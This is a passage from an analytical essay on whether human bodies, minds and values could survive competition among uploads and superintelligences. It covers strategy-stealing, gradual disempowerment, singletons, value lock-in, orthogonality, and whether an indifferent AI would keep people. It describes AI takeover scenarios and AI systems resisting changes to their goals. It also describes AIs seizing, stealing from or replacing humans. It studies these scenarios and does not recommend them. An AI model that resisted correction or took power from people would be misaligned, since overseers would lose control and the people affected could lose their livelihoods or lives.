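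Hanson agreed in the comments that the plan could work, but warned that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe differs from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter asked who would pay for happy lives billions of years away, and worried that the probes might themselves be conscious and miserable. Shulman thought a mission to create something worthwhile would attract more support than one to create only more probes. He also expected the probes to have little computing capacity, so even in the worst case their suffering would be small compared with the happiness at the end.

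### A yearly cost and a final cost

Suppose two groups each own half of the world's resources. One group grows by 3% a year, and the other by 2% because it keeps a human trait that slows its growth. Under the growth model used earlier for such traits, the slower group's share falls from 50% to 27% after a century, 0.7% after five centuries and less than 0.005% after a thousand years, and it keeps falling for as long as the groups grow at these rates.

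Now suppose the second group does without the trait during expansion, grows by the full 3%, and spends 1% of its resources on the trait afterward. It still owns half of everything, and the trait uses 1% of that half, or 0.5% of the total. This share is the same whether expansion lasted a century or a million years.

Few people would want to spend a million years in storage first. But they could also live a human life during the competition without being ruined, as long as its cost stays fixed. Ana's brother, who never uploaded, has investments worth 100 times his yearly living costs. In the first year, those costs reduce the growth of his fortune by one percentage point, as the trait did for the slower group. But as his fortune grows, they take a smaller and smaller percentage of it.

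If a man's investments return 3% a year, and supporting him and then one heir after another costs 1% of his initial savings each year, setting aside a third of those savings at the start will cover the cost forever (1% divided by 3%). In the long run, his family will have about two-thirds as much as a rival who began with the same savings and spent nothing.

This works only if the family wants a fixed amount of human life. If the family grew in step with its income, or wanted an ever larger estate, it would spend the same percentage every year and its share would keep shrinking toward zero. The calculation also assumes that food and shelter prices stay the same, which they might not in an economy run by superintelligences.

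### Rivals that only want to grow

In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith looks for cases in which strategy-stealing fails. He first sets aside some problems he considers less fundamental. People who can't compete at work could leave the work to AIs. An AI may be harder to direct towards something good than towards something easy to measure, such as clicks, but better engineering could remove that handicap. Agents caught in an arms race could agree to stop. The harder problem is a rival whose values give it an advantage.

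His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no other use for them. (During the discussion he came to regret the insulting label and suggested "power maximizer".) Such an agent might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would find this as wasteful as Ana would, since it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. The two of them could therefore agree not to burn galaxies, but they could not make that agreement with a locust, because it wants to burn them anyway.

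Shulman had considered this problem. His Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as the extra speed gained them more than they burned. As the universe filled up, less would be left to gain, so they could stop burning resources well before the end. They would keep pace with the Locusts but might burn much of what they crossed. The loss depends on how much speed they would gain by burning a galaxy, and Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics.

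Good agents could have other disadvantages. They may refuse to lie or steal when their rivals are willing to. If the winning strategy involves suffering or tyranny, copying it would damage what the good agents wanted to protect. Some values may be easier than others to spread by persuasion. Reckless agents might also move faster than careful ones, even if they later make mistakes by their own standards.

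Carlsmith also says that anyone who has to protect frail biological humans is vulnerable. This makes strategy-stealing less promising for human bodies than for uploaded personalities. Ana's AI could hide copies of her file in many places, but her brother needs air, water and a moderate temperature throughout the contest, and an enemy could take him hostage.

During the discussion, Carlsmith admitted that his choice of rival was "a little cheat-sy". Strategy-stealing looks weak if a critic can search all possible values for a set that beats it, but the process that produces actual rivals may never produce a locust. One questioner expected "half-locusts" instead. Carlsmith thought the same pressure would apply to them, because agents who begin to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over those who value it only as a means. A commenter on the talk was less worried, believing that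 whoever reached a galaxy first could probably defend it with few resources.

Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to build spaceships and keep learning, and constant competition might make their world as varied as an ecosystem. He still thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures would limit it.

### Successors with different values

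Strategy-stealing works only if an agent can compete for a very long time without its goals changing. Error-checking can preserve Ana's file, but her AI must change to keep up with its rivals. It may have to redesign itself thousands of times, each time making sure that its cleverer successor still intends to bring her back.

These checks take time and hardware. Bostrom suggests that an upload could appoint a copy of itself to monitor its self-modifications and reverse any that went wrong. But the copy would need a computer to run on, and the upload would have to wait while it checked the changes. A rival that was happy for its successors to flourish whatever they valued could skip the checks, and Carlsmith counts this advantage as another way for strategy-stealing to fail.

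If verifying that successors share an agent's goals always takes a lot of resources, agents with flexible goals will tend to outgrow agents that insist on an exact match. Competition will then go on shaping what agents want as well as what they do. Many people who write about AI instead expect goals and behavior to "decouple" once advanced agents can fix their goals permanently. On this view, any goal could survive if the agent was clever enough to adopt a competitive strategy in the meantime.

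An agent can benefit from being careless about preserving its old values, but only up to a point. If its successors have nothing in common with it, they may prosper, but its own type will not spread. Competition might therefore favour agents that are moderately loyal to their old values. For example, countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet some of those colonies spread the founders' language and customs across a continent.

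Continuing competition over values would be bad for both Ana and the paperclip maximiser. Her AI's descendants might forget why they were supposed to restore her, and the maximiser would have just as much trouble keeping its successors loyal. Human traits might do better if they were built into the successors themselves. Animals still have features hundreds of millions of years old, despite fierce competition. Similarly, the first AIs might pass on some of their traits for a very long time, but nobody could be sure in advance which ones.

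Human traits could also spread by conversion. Bostrom worries that some eudaemonic agents or their children will lose interest in play and love, and points out that at least as many agents would have to change in the other direction to make up for it. A small number of converts can also offset a competitive handicap. If a trait slows its holders' growth by 1% a year, one in a thousand of the agents without the trait adopts it each year, and nobody gives it up, then its share settles at 10% instead of falling towards zero.

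University education has also spread without giving a reproductive advantage. Bostrom cites research from 2001 in which women with a university education had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Education could still spread because people get it from teachers rather than inheriting it from their parents. If future minds could learn to enjoy music or friendship from one another, these tastes might last even if they brought no advantage. This would not work for minds that are unwilling to learn, such as a locust's.

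### Competition as a source of human values

Millidge doubts that human traits are a net disadvantage. Plankton compete intensely and have few obvious niches, yet they are enormously diverse. If harsh competition removed everything except the ability to reproduce, he argues, the ocean should contain one perfect species of plankton. One reason for the diversity is that an organism has limited energy and cannot be the best at everything. Another is that any species that becomes common creates opportunities for species that live off it or specialise in fighting it.

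A trait that is a handicap in most jobs might therefore still be an advantage in a few. This is a reason to expect variety, but a varied population of superintelligences could contain nothing that resembles a human being.

Millidge therefore explains how particular human drives would have helped in competition. Affection helps allies stay together. Play and curiosity make animals explore. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to stop any one person from becoming too powerful. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as honour, duty and justice, which help much larger groups cooperate.

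He sets out conditions for competing AIs to develop similar values. The agents need roughly equal power, or the strongest can ignore everyone else. They must gain from trading, be able to communicate, and remember who cheated them. There must also be some cheating to guard against. Their ability to calculate must be limited, because a rule such as "don't steal" is a shortcut for agents who cannot work out the consequences of every theft.

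Millidge acknowledges that AIs may not meet all these conditions. If they can read one another's thoughts, cheating may become impossible, and they would no longer need honour to prevent it. If they can calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, they need no rule against it. They might even merge instead of trading. For some of these reasons, he thinks they could cooperate far better than humans do. Cooperation could then last without the feelings that made it possible among humans.

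One commenter on the keynote distinguished caring about a friend from finding the friend useful. Someone who has used an appointment calendar for five years may switch as soon as somebody suggests a better one. An AI that was friendly because friendship was useful could drop its friends in the same way, even if it had long since stopped thinking about the reason. The commenter wanted real friendship to exist in the distant future and did not think this kind would count.

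Another commenter suggested that humans had become good mainly to other humans of similar power, and that their treatment of other species was a discouraging precedent. Carlsmith similarly says that competition in the locust world might reward cooperation but would not reward kindness to the weak.

A reply in the comments, apparently by Millidge, concedes much of this. It says that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not always do so. Cooperation may be a common outcome, but it might not include humans or preserve the values people care about. In the talk, Millidge proposes connecting human brains directly to the AI economy so that people can take part in it. This might keep some humans powerful enough to be worth cooperating with, but it would not help those who wanted to stay as they were.

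### Living on property

Unmodified people who owned enough might not need to be useful to superintelligences. Ana's brother could hold shares in companies run by AIs and live on the dividends. Bostrom accepts that strictly enforcing property rights might limit the damage to resources that eudaemonic agents did not own at the start, but he doubts that anyone could rely on this in the long run.

Powerful agents might rob weaker ones, in a single coup or through many small attacks. They could also persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Theft would happen in both directions, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Even perfect enforcement of property rights would not give eudaemonic agents a claim to the rest of the universe, which nobody owns yet.

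Property rights would also have to last for a very long time. If the brother's family had a 1% chance each year of losing everything, it would have a 37% chance of still being rich after a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after a thousand years.

Bostrom sees some hope if a war over property broke out. Shifting alliances could include both eudaemonic agents and others, since the war would probably not set all the eudaemonic agents against everyone else. Each alliance might bargain for extra members. If advanced minds could prove that their commitments were permanent, perhaps by letting others scan them, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on terms that protected them forever. The winners would then amount to a singleton. But this would help only those who had something to offer while the alliances were forming, and many others might die in the war.

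*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without a war or a coup. In the US, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them, and governments need people to pay taxes. Institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people in these ways. If AIs do the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep representing its citizens.

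Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. This resembles Bostrom's distinction between falling behind and dying out, and they suggest how the first could lead to the second. Owners of AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, then use their political power to become richer still. Kulveit and colleagues also note that "property can be seized". Past regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they relied on those people, but a state run by AIs might not rely on them.

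People could also run out of money while their property rights remained intact. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. If the brother's living costs rise by 3% a year, as fast as his investments, each year's expenses use up 1% of his original fortune, and after 100 years nothing is left. He could protect himself by buying a farm and its energy supply instead of shares. But as the land became more valuable to AIs, a government might tax it on its market value, or buy it compulsorily for a data centre.

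Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account of gradual decline leaves out conflict. In that account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and nearly all the feedback makes matters worse. He expects people to organise, fight back and change course, perhaps well before AI has taken their jobs. The expectation of powerful AI could set off an upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins a sound bank.

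This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture, but this does not show that resistance would fail. Conflict could also harm the people it was meant to protect, for instance if a frightened government confiscated the AI companies that Ana's brother had put his savings into. And the power to resist would not last, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People who wanted lasting protection for their property would have to secure it before AIs had replaced most of their labour.

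## If competition ended, would human traits be kept?

A family that lives on its investments is at risk as long as it has stronger rivals, and so is an uploaded person whose AI has hidden her file until the competition is over. If competition ended, a human trait could last indefinitely without bringing any advantage, but whoever was in charge could also abolish it with a single order. Whether human traits were kept would depend on whether anyone could end or steer the competition, and on what the winner wanted to keep.

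### Preventing rivals or changing the rewards

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom sees only two solutions if competition is on course to eliminate eudaemonic agents. People could prevent fitter rivals from arising, or change what society rewards so that eudaemonic agents become the fittest.

Error-checking could stop uploads from changing when they are copied, but not when they learn or install new parts. Ana, the uploaded nurse, might buy a program that makes her better at accounts and find a year later that she no longer cares about anything else. To rule this out, a government might have to ban all enhancement and experiment, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up their leisure to do it, and he sees no practical and ethical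 way to remove them from the population.

He therefore prefers to change the rewards. A government could ban people from outsourcing their thinking, but it would lose the work that outsourced programs do best. Taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds would preserve more of that work, because people would still outsource the tasks where doing so was most profitable.

The tax might not have to be large. Suppose eudaemonic agents own 10% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 2% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. A yearly tax of 0.1% on everyone else's wealth, paid to the eudaemonic agents, would keep their share at 10% for as long as it lasted. Everyone else owns nine times as much, so the tax would add 0.9% a year to the eudaemonic agents' wealth, and both groups' wealth would then grow by 2.9% a year.

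Bostrom argues that if eudaemonic agents depended on private funding instead of a tax, most people who want them to exist would leave the paying to others. If a million people want such lives to exist in the distant future, each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else. The eudaemonic agents then disappear, although all million people would have preferred to pay into a common fund.

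A single country could introduce the tax, but Bostrom thinks competition would then continue between countries. A neighbour with no eudaemonic agents to support would grow faster and eventually dominate. Rulers who foresaw this might abolish the tax before their country fell behind. He concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could control evolution in the long run.

With the growth rates above, the country would grow by 2.9% a year and its neighbour by 3%. The country's share of their combined wealth would take about 9,200 years to fall from 99% to 1%. Bostrom expects such shifts to happen much faster in an economy of uploads.

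A singleton could take forms other than a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code so widespread that it enforced itself. A singleton could keep control of distant star systems by giving every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on to any successors. It could also require stricter checks on those successors as technology improved.

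His claim that only a singleton could preserve human traits is open to doubt. If strategy-stealing works, a small power could compete fully now and spend on human traits later. A country that nobody could invade might also be able to fall behind safely.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, allows for both possibilities. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers could, so they had larger populations and tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called the change humanity's worst mistake,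 but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world.

The modern world seems to offer more choice. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks they could compete better if they didn't. He suspects rapid technological change has protected such policies, because new inventions change which policies are best before countries with better ones can displace the others. If technology stopped advancing, selection would have time to eliminate the less competitive policies.

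He argues that any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

No state has ever ruled the whole world. One might in future, by agreement or conquest, especially if its economy suddenly pulled ahead. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration raising a country's share from 15% to 95%. But several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life.

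Separate powers can sometimes coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Advanced powers might do something similar with "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement.

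The rivals would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the robots. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard that could be. Entrants had to write software for nuclear weapons inspections that looked honest to expert readers but would accept fake warheads. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material. Some writers expect AIs to avoid this problem by showing one another their code, but Assadi doubts that AIs resembling today's would understand their own code much better than people understand their brains.

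If defence were easy enough, coordination would be unnecessary. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet cross the ocean to reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, so none can attack another. But anyone relying on this isolation would have to stay competitive until then.

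Assadi combines the three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no odds of his own. If each of the three conditions has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the minimum probability of an evolutionary future is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. This assumes that such a future is inevitable once all three have failed. The probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and do nothing to stop competition. A 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first would reduce the 12.5% to 10%.

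The formula is most useful against people who dismiss the whole idea. If the three conditions are equally likely to fail, the minimum falls below 1% only when each has no more than about a 21% chance of failing. Giving odds that low requires a lot of confidence in institutions and technologies that don't exist yet.

However, 12.5% is not the chance that human traits will disappear. Competition could produce a future nobody chose and still leave people with a sense of humour, if humour helped them compete. A world government could also prevent an evolutionary future and then decide to abolish human bodies.

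### Making values permanent

A government that protected human traits would have to keep wanting to. Governments change their minds partly because rulers die and their successors disagree. Assadi explains how AI could prevent this. An AI running the government would not age, and error-checking could preserve its values in far more detail than a written constitution can. If its goals drifted anyway, somebody might be able to reset it to an earlier state.

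*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses this as one form of value lock-in, in which a group makes its views and values permanent. A regime could store a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with new copies. Two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it. Religious parents might use advances in neuroscience to make their children's beliefs much harder to change.

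Lock-in preserves whatever values are in force at the time. Assadi points out that competition can change what people want before anyone can stop it. If uploads had spent a century learning to despise leisure and then formed a world government, they might make that contempt permanent.

Such control could also be dangerous. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no other country to compare theirs with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Bostrom accepts that a singleton might make oppression worldwide and permanent. A regime like this might keep human bodies and brains healthy but try to remove defiance or curiosity from people's personalities.

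Hanson worries that a world government without competitors might slowly decay, as old firms and legal systems seem to. If it collapsed, competition would start again, perhaps between successors with no interest in keeping human traits.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we can't rely on a superintelligence being wise enough to see what is valuable in human life. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A mind could be extremely skilled at all of these and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on an island.

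The thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that anyone who fully understood them would act on. Bostrom argues that a mind might be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand those facts. The thesis also supports the case that human traits could be kept, because a superintelligence that loved jokes would not have to outgrow them.

Agents also tend to protect the goals they have. An AI that wants there to be many paperclips in a thousand years will probably get more of them if it still wants them then, so it has a reason to resist changes to its goals. Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal to win other agents' trust, or because they would prefer that goal. It might want to become a different sort of agent, such as a more compassionate one. It might also delete a goal that took up a lot of storage and would rarely affect its decisions.

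A superintelligence without rivals would have plenty of storage and little need to win anyone's trust, so most of these exceptions would rarely apply to it. Its final goals would probably be more stable than those of competing agents, so the goals it started with would be very important.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn from human writing, in which knowledge and values are mixed. A model asked to design a paperclip factory searches for steps that would seem plausible to human authors, and Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero. He adds that an AI that judged every step only by its effect on one goal would have to compare more options than any computer could handle, and that values learned from people narrow the search.

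This is a good reason to expect an AI trained on human writing to start with something like human values. But Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and language models are only one kind of mind. An estimate of zero is also too confident, because the right prompt can bring out a persona that a model almost never shows by default. A superintelligence with a single goal would not have to consider every option, because it would need only better plans than its opponents. A chess program can beat the world champion without examining every possible game.

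### What different superintelligences would keep

If the singleton were an AI that served human wishes, it would keep bodies, brains and personalities for as long as people asked it to, though people might come to want something else. It might also serve only a few people. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could concentrate almost all power in one country, one company or even one person. A dictator with a loyal robot army could ignore everyone else, so whether human traits were kept could depend on what that one person wanted.

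An obedient AI could also take its instructions too literally. Heylighen retells an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI told to maximise happiness measures it by counting smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. An AI told to preserve human laughter might likewise produce many recordings of it without preserving any people.

Now suppose the singleton is Ana, after many improvements to her mind. Bostrom thinks an upload might inherit the original person's motives and keep some of them as it became superintelligent, although careless uploading or upgrading could corrupt them. Ana would want to protect her goals, and with no rivals she could take as long as she liked to check each change to her mind.

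But this would not protect all her traits. Ana wants her brother to be happy, so she would take care to preserve that wish. She might not want to keep her short temper, and could delete it because it made her worse at looking after him. She could delete her simulated hands for the same reason. An agent's tendency to protect its goals therefore preserves attachments and values better than temperament, and it preserves a body only if the agent wants one.

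Ana might even change her attachments on purpose. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Ana could similarly choose to become attached to something no human has ever loved. Other people couldn't be sure that she would keep caring about them too.

The remaining possibility is an AI that is indifferent to people. Bostrom doubts that it would ever have enough resources for its own purposes, so it might not leave them alone. Even if it cared only about one small region of space, it could use the rest of the universe to build defences and to calculate better plans for that region. An AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might make them and then keep using more resources to check that there were really 32. People would be using matter and energy that an indifferent AI could use, and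 they might try to switch it off. If the AI kept them, that would probably be because they were useful.

### Would an indifferent AI need people?

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the website of their 2025 book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would find humans a hindrance at almost any task. A human-AI chess team already does worse than the AI alone, and doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often make worse diagnoses than the AI does by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would not need people for their variety of opinions, because it could design AI minds that were far more varied than humans and used less energy. In their view, an AI would keep people around only if they were the best way for it to get something it wanted.

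In chess and diagnosis, the human and the AI work on the same problem. These cases do not rule out that an AI could gain by leaving some jobs to people while it did others. The economist Henry Thompson bases his more hopeful view on that possibility.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that places no value on human welfare and needs zinc, which people own and produce. Even if it could produce zinc better than people do, it might gain more by leaving that work to them and using its computing time to design spacecraft. Economists call this *comparative advantage*.

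If people could punish theft, the AI would buy the zinc. If it was too strong to punish but had rivals, people could move to whichever AI took the least. An AI with no rivals would have neither of these reasons to hold back. But Thompson argues that it would have what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, meaning that a ruler who can take a share of everything his subjects produce will lose income if he ruins them.

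Suppose the AI can either seize everything this year, after which people have little reason to produce more, or take a moderate tax every year. Let *S* be the amount it gets in the year it seizes everything, *s* the smaller amount it gets in each later year, and *T* the yearly tax. Let *δ* be the value it puts on a tonne of zinc next year, compared with a tonne now. The tax is at least as good for the AI if:

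δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose an AI could either seize 100 tonnes of zinc now and 10 tonnes a year afterwards, or collect 40 tonnes in tax every year. The right-hand side would be 60/90, or two-thirds, so an AI that valued next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's would choose the tax. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future, since an impatient AI would be more inclined to take everything at once.

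He also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. The AI would have to pay in advance if it wanted more zinc.

The weakness in this argument is that Thompson's AI can trade with people, steal from them, tax them or ignore them, but cannot replace them. Comparative advantage shows that people could still produce something of value, but not that their output would be worth more than the land, energy and materials they use. If the AI could replace the miners' farms and towns with machines that produced 200 tonnes a year, it would do better without the people. Patience would make things worse for them, because a patient AI would be more willing to wait while it built the machines. Thompson's case for restraint is therefore strongest in the early years, when replacing people would still take a lot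 of resources. In the long run, Yudkowsky and Soares are more likely to be right.

Even if people stayed useful, their traits might change. Thompson extends his argument to slavery, where a patient owner would avoid torture if it reduced output. By the same reasoning, the owner would have an incentive to breed or edit people to work harder and complain less. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example of chickens to warn how companies might treat digital minds. Farms slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, and breeders have made them grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s. Chickens are numerous because people find them useful, but breeders have kept only the traits that suit the farm.

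### The price of keeping everyone

An AI might also keep people simply because it cost so little. Moravec's figures in *Pigs in Cyberspace* show how cheap storage could be. He allows 10^18 bits for one person with a simulated body and surroundings, which is probably too much. Ten billion people would then take 10^28 bits. He puts the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10^56 and assumes that every 100 atoms could store one bit, so the whole solar system could hold 10^54 bits. The share needed for ten billion people is:

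10^28 / 10^54 = 10^−26

That is one part in a hundred trillion trillion. The storage would use about 10^30 atoms, which would weigh about 47 tonnes if they were silicon, roughly as much as a loaded lorry.

Running the uploads would take a larger share. The earlier estimate for a neuron-by-neuron emulation on present-day chips was 290 kilowatts. At that rate, ten billion uploads would use about 3 × 10^15 watts, or about one part in 130 billion of the Sun's output.

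Biological people would take far more resources to keep because they need a habitable planet. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and receives roughly one part in two billion of its light. An AI that owned the whole solar system could therefore leave Earth alone and give up very little mass or sunlight.

But an AI would still need a reason to keep people, even if doing so took few resources. People throw away old receipts that would be easy to keep, because they have no use for them. If an AI placed no value on people, it would gain nothing by using even one lorry-load of silicon to keep them, and it could always use that silicon for something it did value, such as more paperclips.

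Keeping people would take few resources, but that matters only if the AI has some other reason to keep them. An AI with even a minor interest in humanity's survival could satisfy it with a negligible share of its resources. A small chance of a reward might also be enough. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might suspect it was living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and that this could affect what it did. If it thought the other might reward it for sparing people, it could do so with very few resources, though it might just as easily guess that the other wanted something else.

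Curiosity about the past is another possible motive, but Moravec says that superminds, depending on their purpose, might alter the re-created lives for artistic effect. An AI interested only in history could also store all ten billion people for reference and never run any of them.

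## Would people still want to stay human as their values and identities change?

An obedient superintelligence would keep human traits only while people wanted them, and over a few centuries people might change their minds. *Value drift* is a gradual change in what a person, a population or an AI system wants, whether or not they would have approved of the change beforehand. For example, Ana, the uploaded nurse, might come to think of grief as people now think of toothache, and be glad to get rid of it.

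One possible reply to the evolutionary-advantage argument is that people's values will change, and people seem to lose nothing when they give up what they no longer want. This reply combines three claims: that people will come to discard human traits willingly, that today's preferences are a poor guide to later ones, and that a person whose identity has changed a great deal has not necessarily been lost. Only the third disputes that the change would be a loss. If the first is right, human traits are more likely to disappear, because some people would give them up before competition forced them to.

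### How changing values could speed up the loss

Under the growth model used earlier, a trait that slows its holders' growth by 1% a year takes about 920 years to fall from 99% of the population to 1%. That assumes nobody who has the trait ever gives it up. Suppose instead that a fraction *c* of the trait's holders abandon it each year because they no longer value it. If *p* is the share of the population with the trait and *s* is the yearly handicap, the share changes at the rate:

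dp/dt = −p × [c + s(1 − p)]

If 2% of holders give up the trait each year, its share falls from 99% to 1% in about 170 years with a 1% handicap and about 230 years with no handicap. The trait could therefore disappear even if a world government ended competition and reduced *s* to zero. People can also adopt a trait, as in the earlier example where a few converts kept its share at 10%, so the outcome depends on how many people change their minds in each direction.

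A population's values can also change without anybody changing their mind. Bostrom points out that most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible; if they did, they would be eager to donate sperm and eggs. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects our descendants would evolve desires better suited to those conditions, perhaps a direct wish for many children or an instinctive dislike of birth control. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious sect that opposes birth control. Research from 1953 found that Hutterite women had nine children on average. The sect could become a larger share of the population even if its children held exactly the same values as their parents.

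Something similar could happen to uploads who love leisure. If workaholics outnumbered them a million to one, a survey would find that almost no uploads cared about leisure. But those who had loved it might still love it, so the survey wouldn't show that they had willingly given it up.

### How well people predict their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson tested whether people underestimate how much they will change. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

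In the main study, 7,519 people took a ten-item personality test. Some then took it again as they would have answered ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the recollections of people ten years older, such as 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds. People expected to change less over a given decade of life than people ten years older remembered changing, and the gap was about the same size at all ages.

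The pattern also appeared when 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success, and when 7,130 people answered questions about their best friend and their favourite music, food, holidays and hobbies. In both cases the gap was smaller among older people but did not disappear. In another study, of 170 people, those asked about their current favourite band would pay an average of $129 to see it in ten years' time, while those asked about their favourite band of ten years ago would pay only $80 to see it that week.

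Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had relied on people's memories of themselves instead of measuring how much they had changed. Perhaps the predictions were right and people exaggerated how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality with data from 3,808 American adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement between two sets of answers, where a higher score means less change, the Americans scored 0.52. In the French sample, remembered change gave almost the same score, 0.51, while predicted change gave 0.65.

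This evidence is helpful, but it may make the predictions look worse than they were. People answer a questionnaire slightly differently from day to day even if their personality hasn't changed. This lowers the agreement between two tests taken years apart, but not between the French predictors' two sets of answers, which they gave in one sitting. The two samples also took different tests.

Busseri and Harris (2020) report that their earlier study, which followed the same American adults over time, found no such illusion about life satisfaction. Most participants either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected it to change too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) disputed that conclusion in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*. Even if the conclusion is correct, people may still underestimate how much their personalities and values will change, since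 a woman could be as satisfied at fifty as she was at forty after changing her religion, her career and most of her friends.

Some researchers doubt that adults change much. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises a journal article that attributed changes found in a long-running German survey to ageing. According to the post, differences between generations are large, changes within individuals over short intervals are tiny, and history explains the trends better than age does.

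If that is right, most adults could keep wanting to be human for a long time, while each new generation cared about it less. Uploads who never died would slow this generational change. But these studies only included people who couldn't edit their brains. Even a very stable person might change quickly if she could remove an emotion in an afternoon.

### What people say about longer lives and copied minds

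Attitudes to radical life extension are hard to measure because people answer with their present circumstances in mind. Bostrom reports that many people say they would like to live to between 85 and 90. He suspects that they are imagining extra years of illness, and that most would take a pill that reliably kept them young and healthy.

He thinks people's choices at work may be better evidence than their answers. One review of such choices estimated the median "value of a statistical life" for American workers at about $7 million, which means that workers want roughly $700 more a year to accept an additional one-in-10,000 annual risk of death. This shows that people care a lot about staying alive, but not that they would accept a different kind of body or mind to do so, since someone could want to live for 500 years as an ordinary human.

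Uploading raises the further question of whether the person who wakes up in the computer is the one who went to sleep. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives more detail from the 2009 survey that Shulman used, in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person and builds a copy elsewhere. Of the 931 who took part, 38% favoured survival and 31% death, but their answers varied greatly with their theory of identity:

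| What makes someone the same person over time | Philosophers who favoured this view | Of these, said the person survives | Of these, said the person dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological links, such as memory | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| The same living brain or body | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Some further fact beyond these | 12% | 33% | 47% |

So a person who changed their theory of identity might also change their mind about uploading, even if they still cared about the same things. An observer could mistake this change of belief for value drift.

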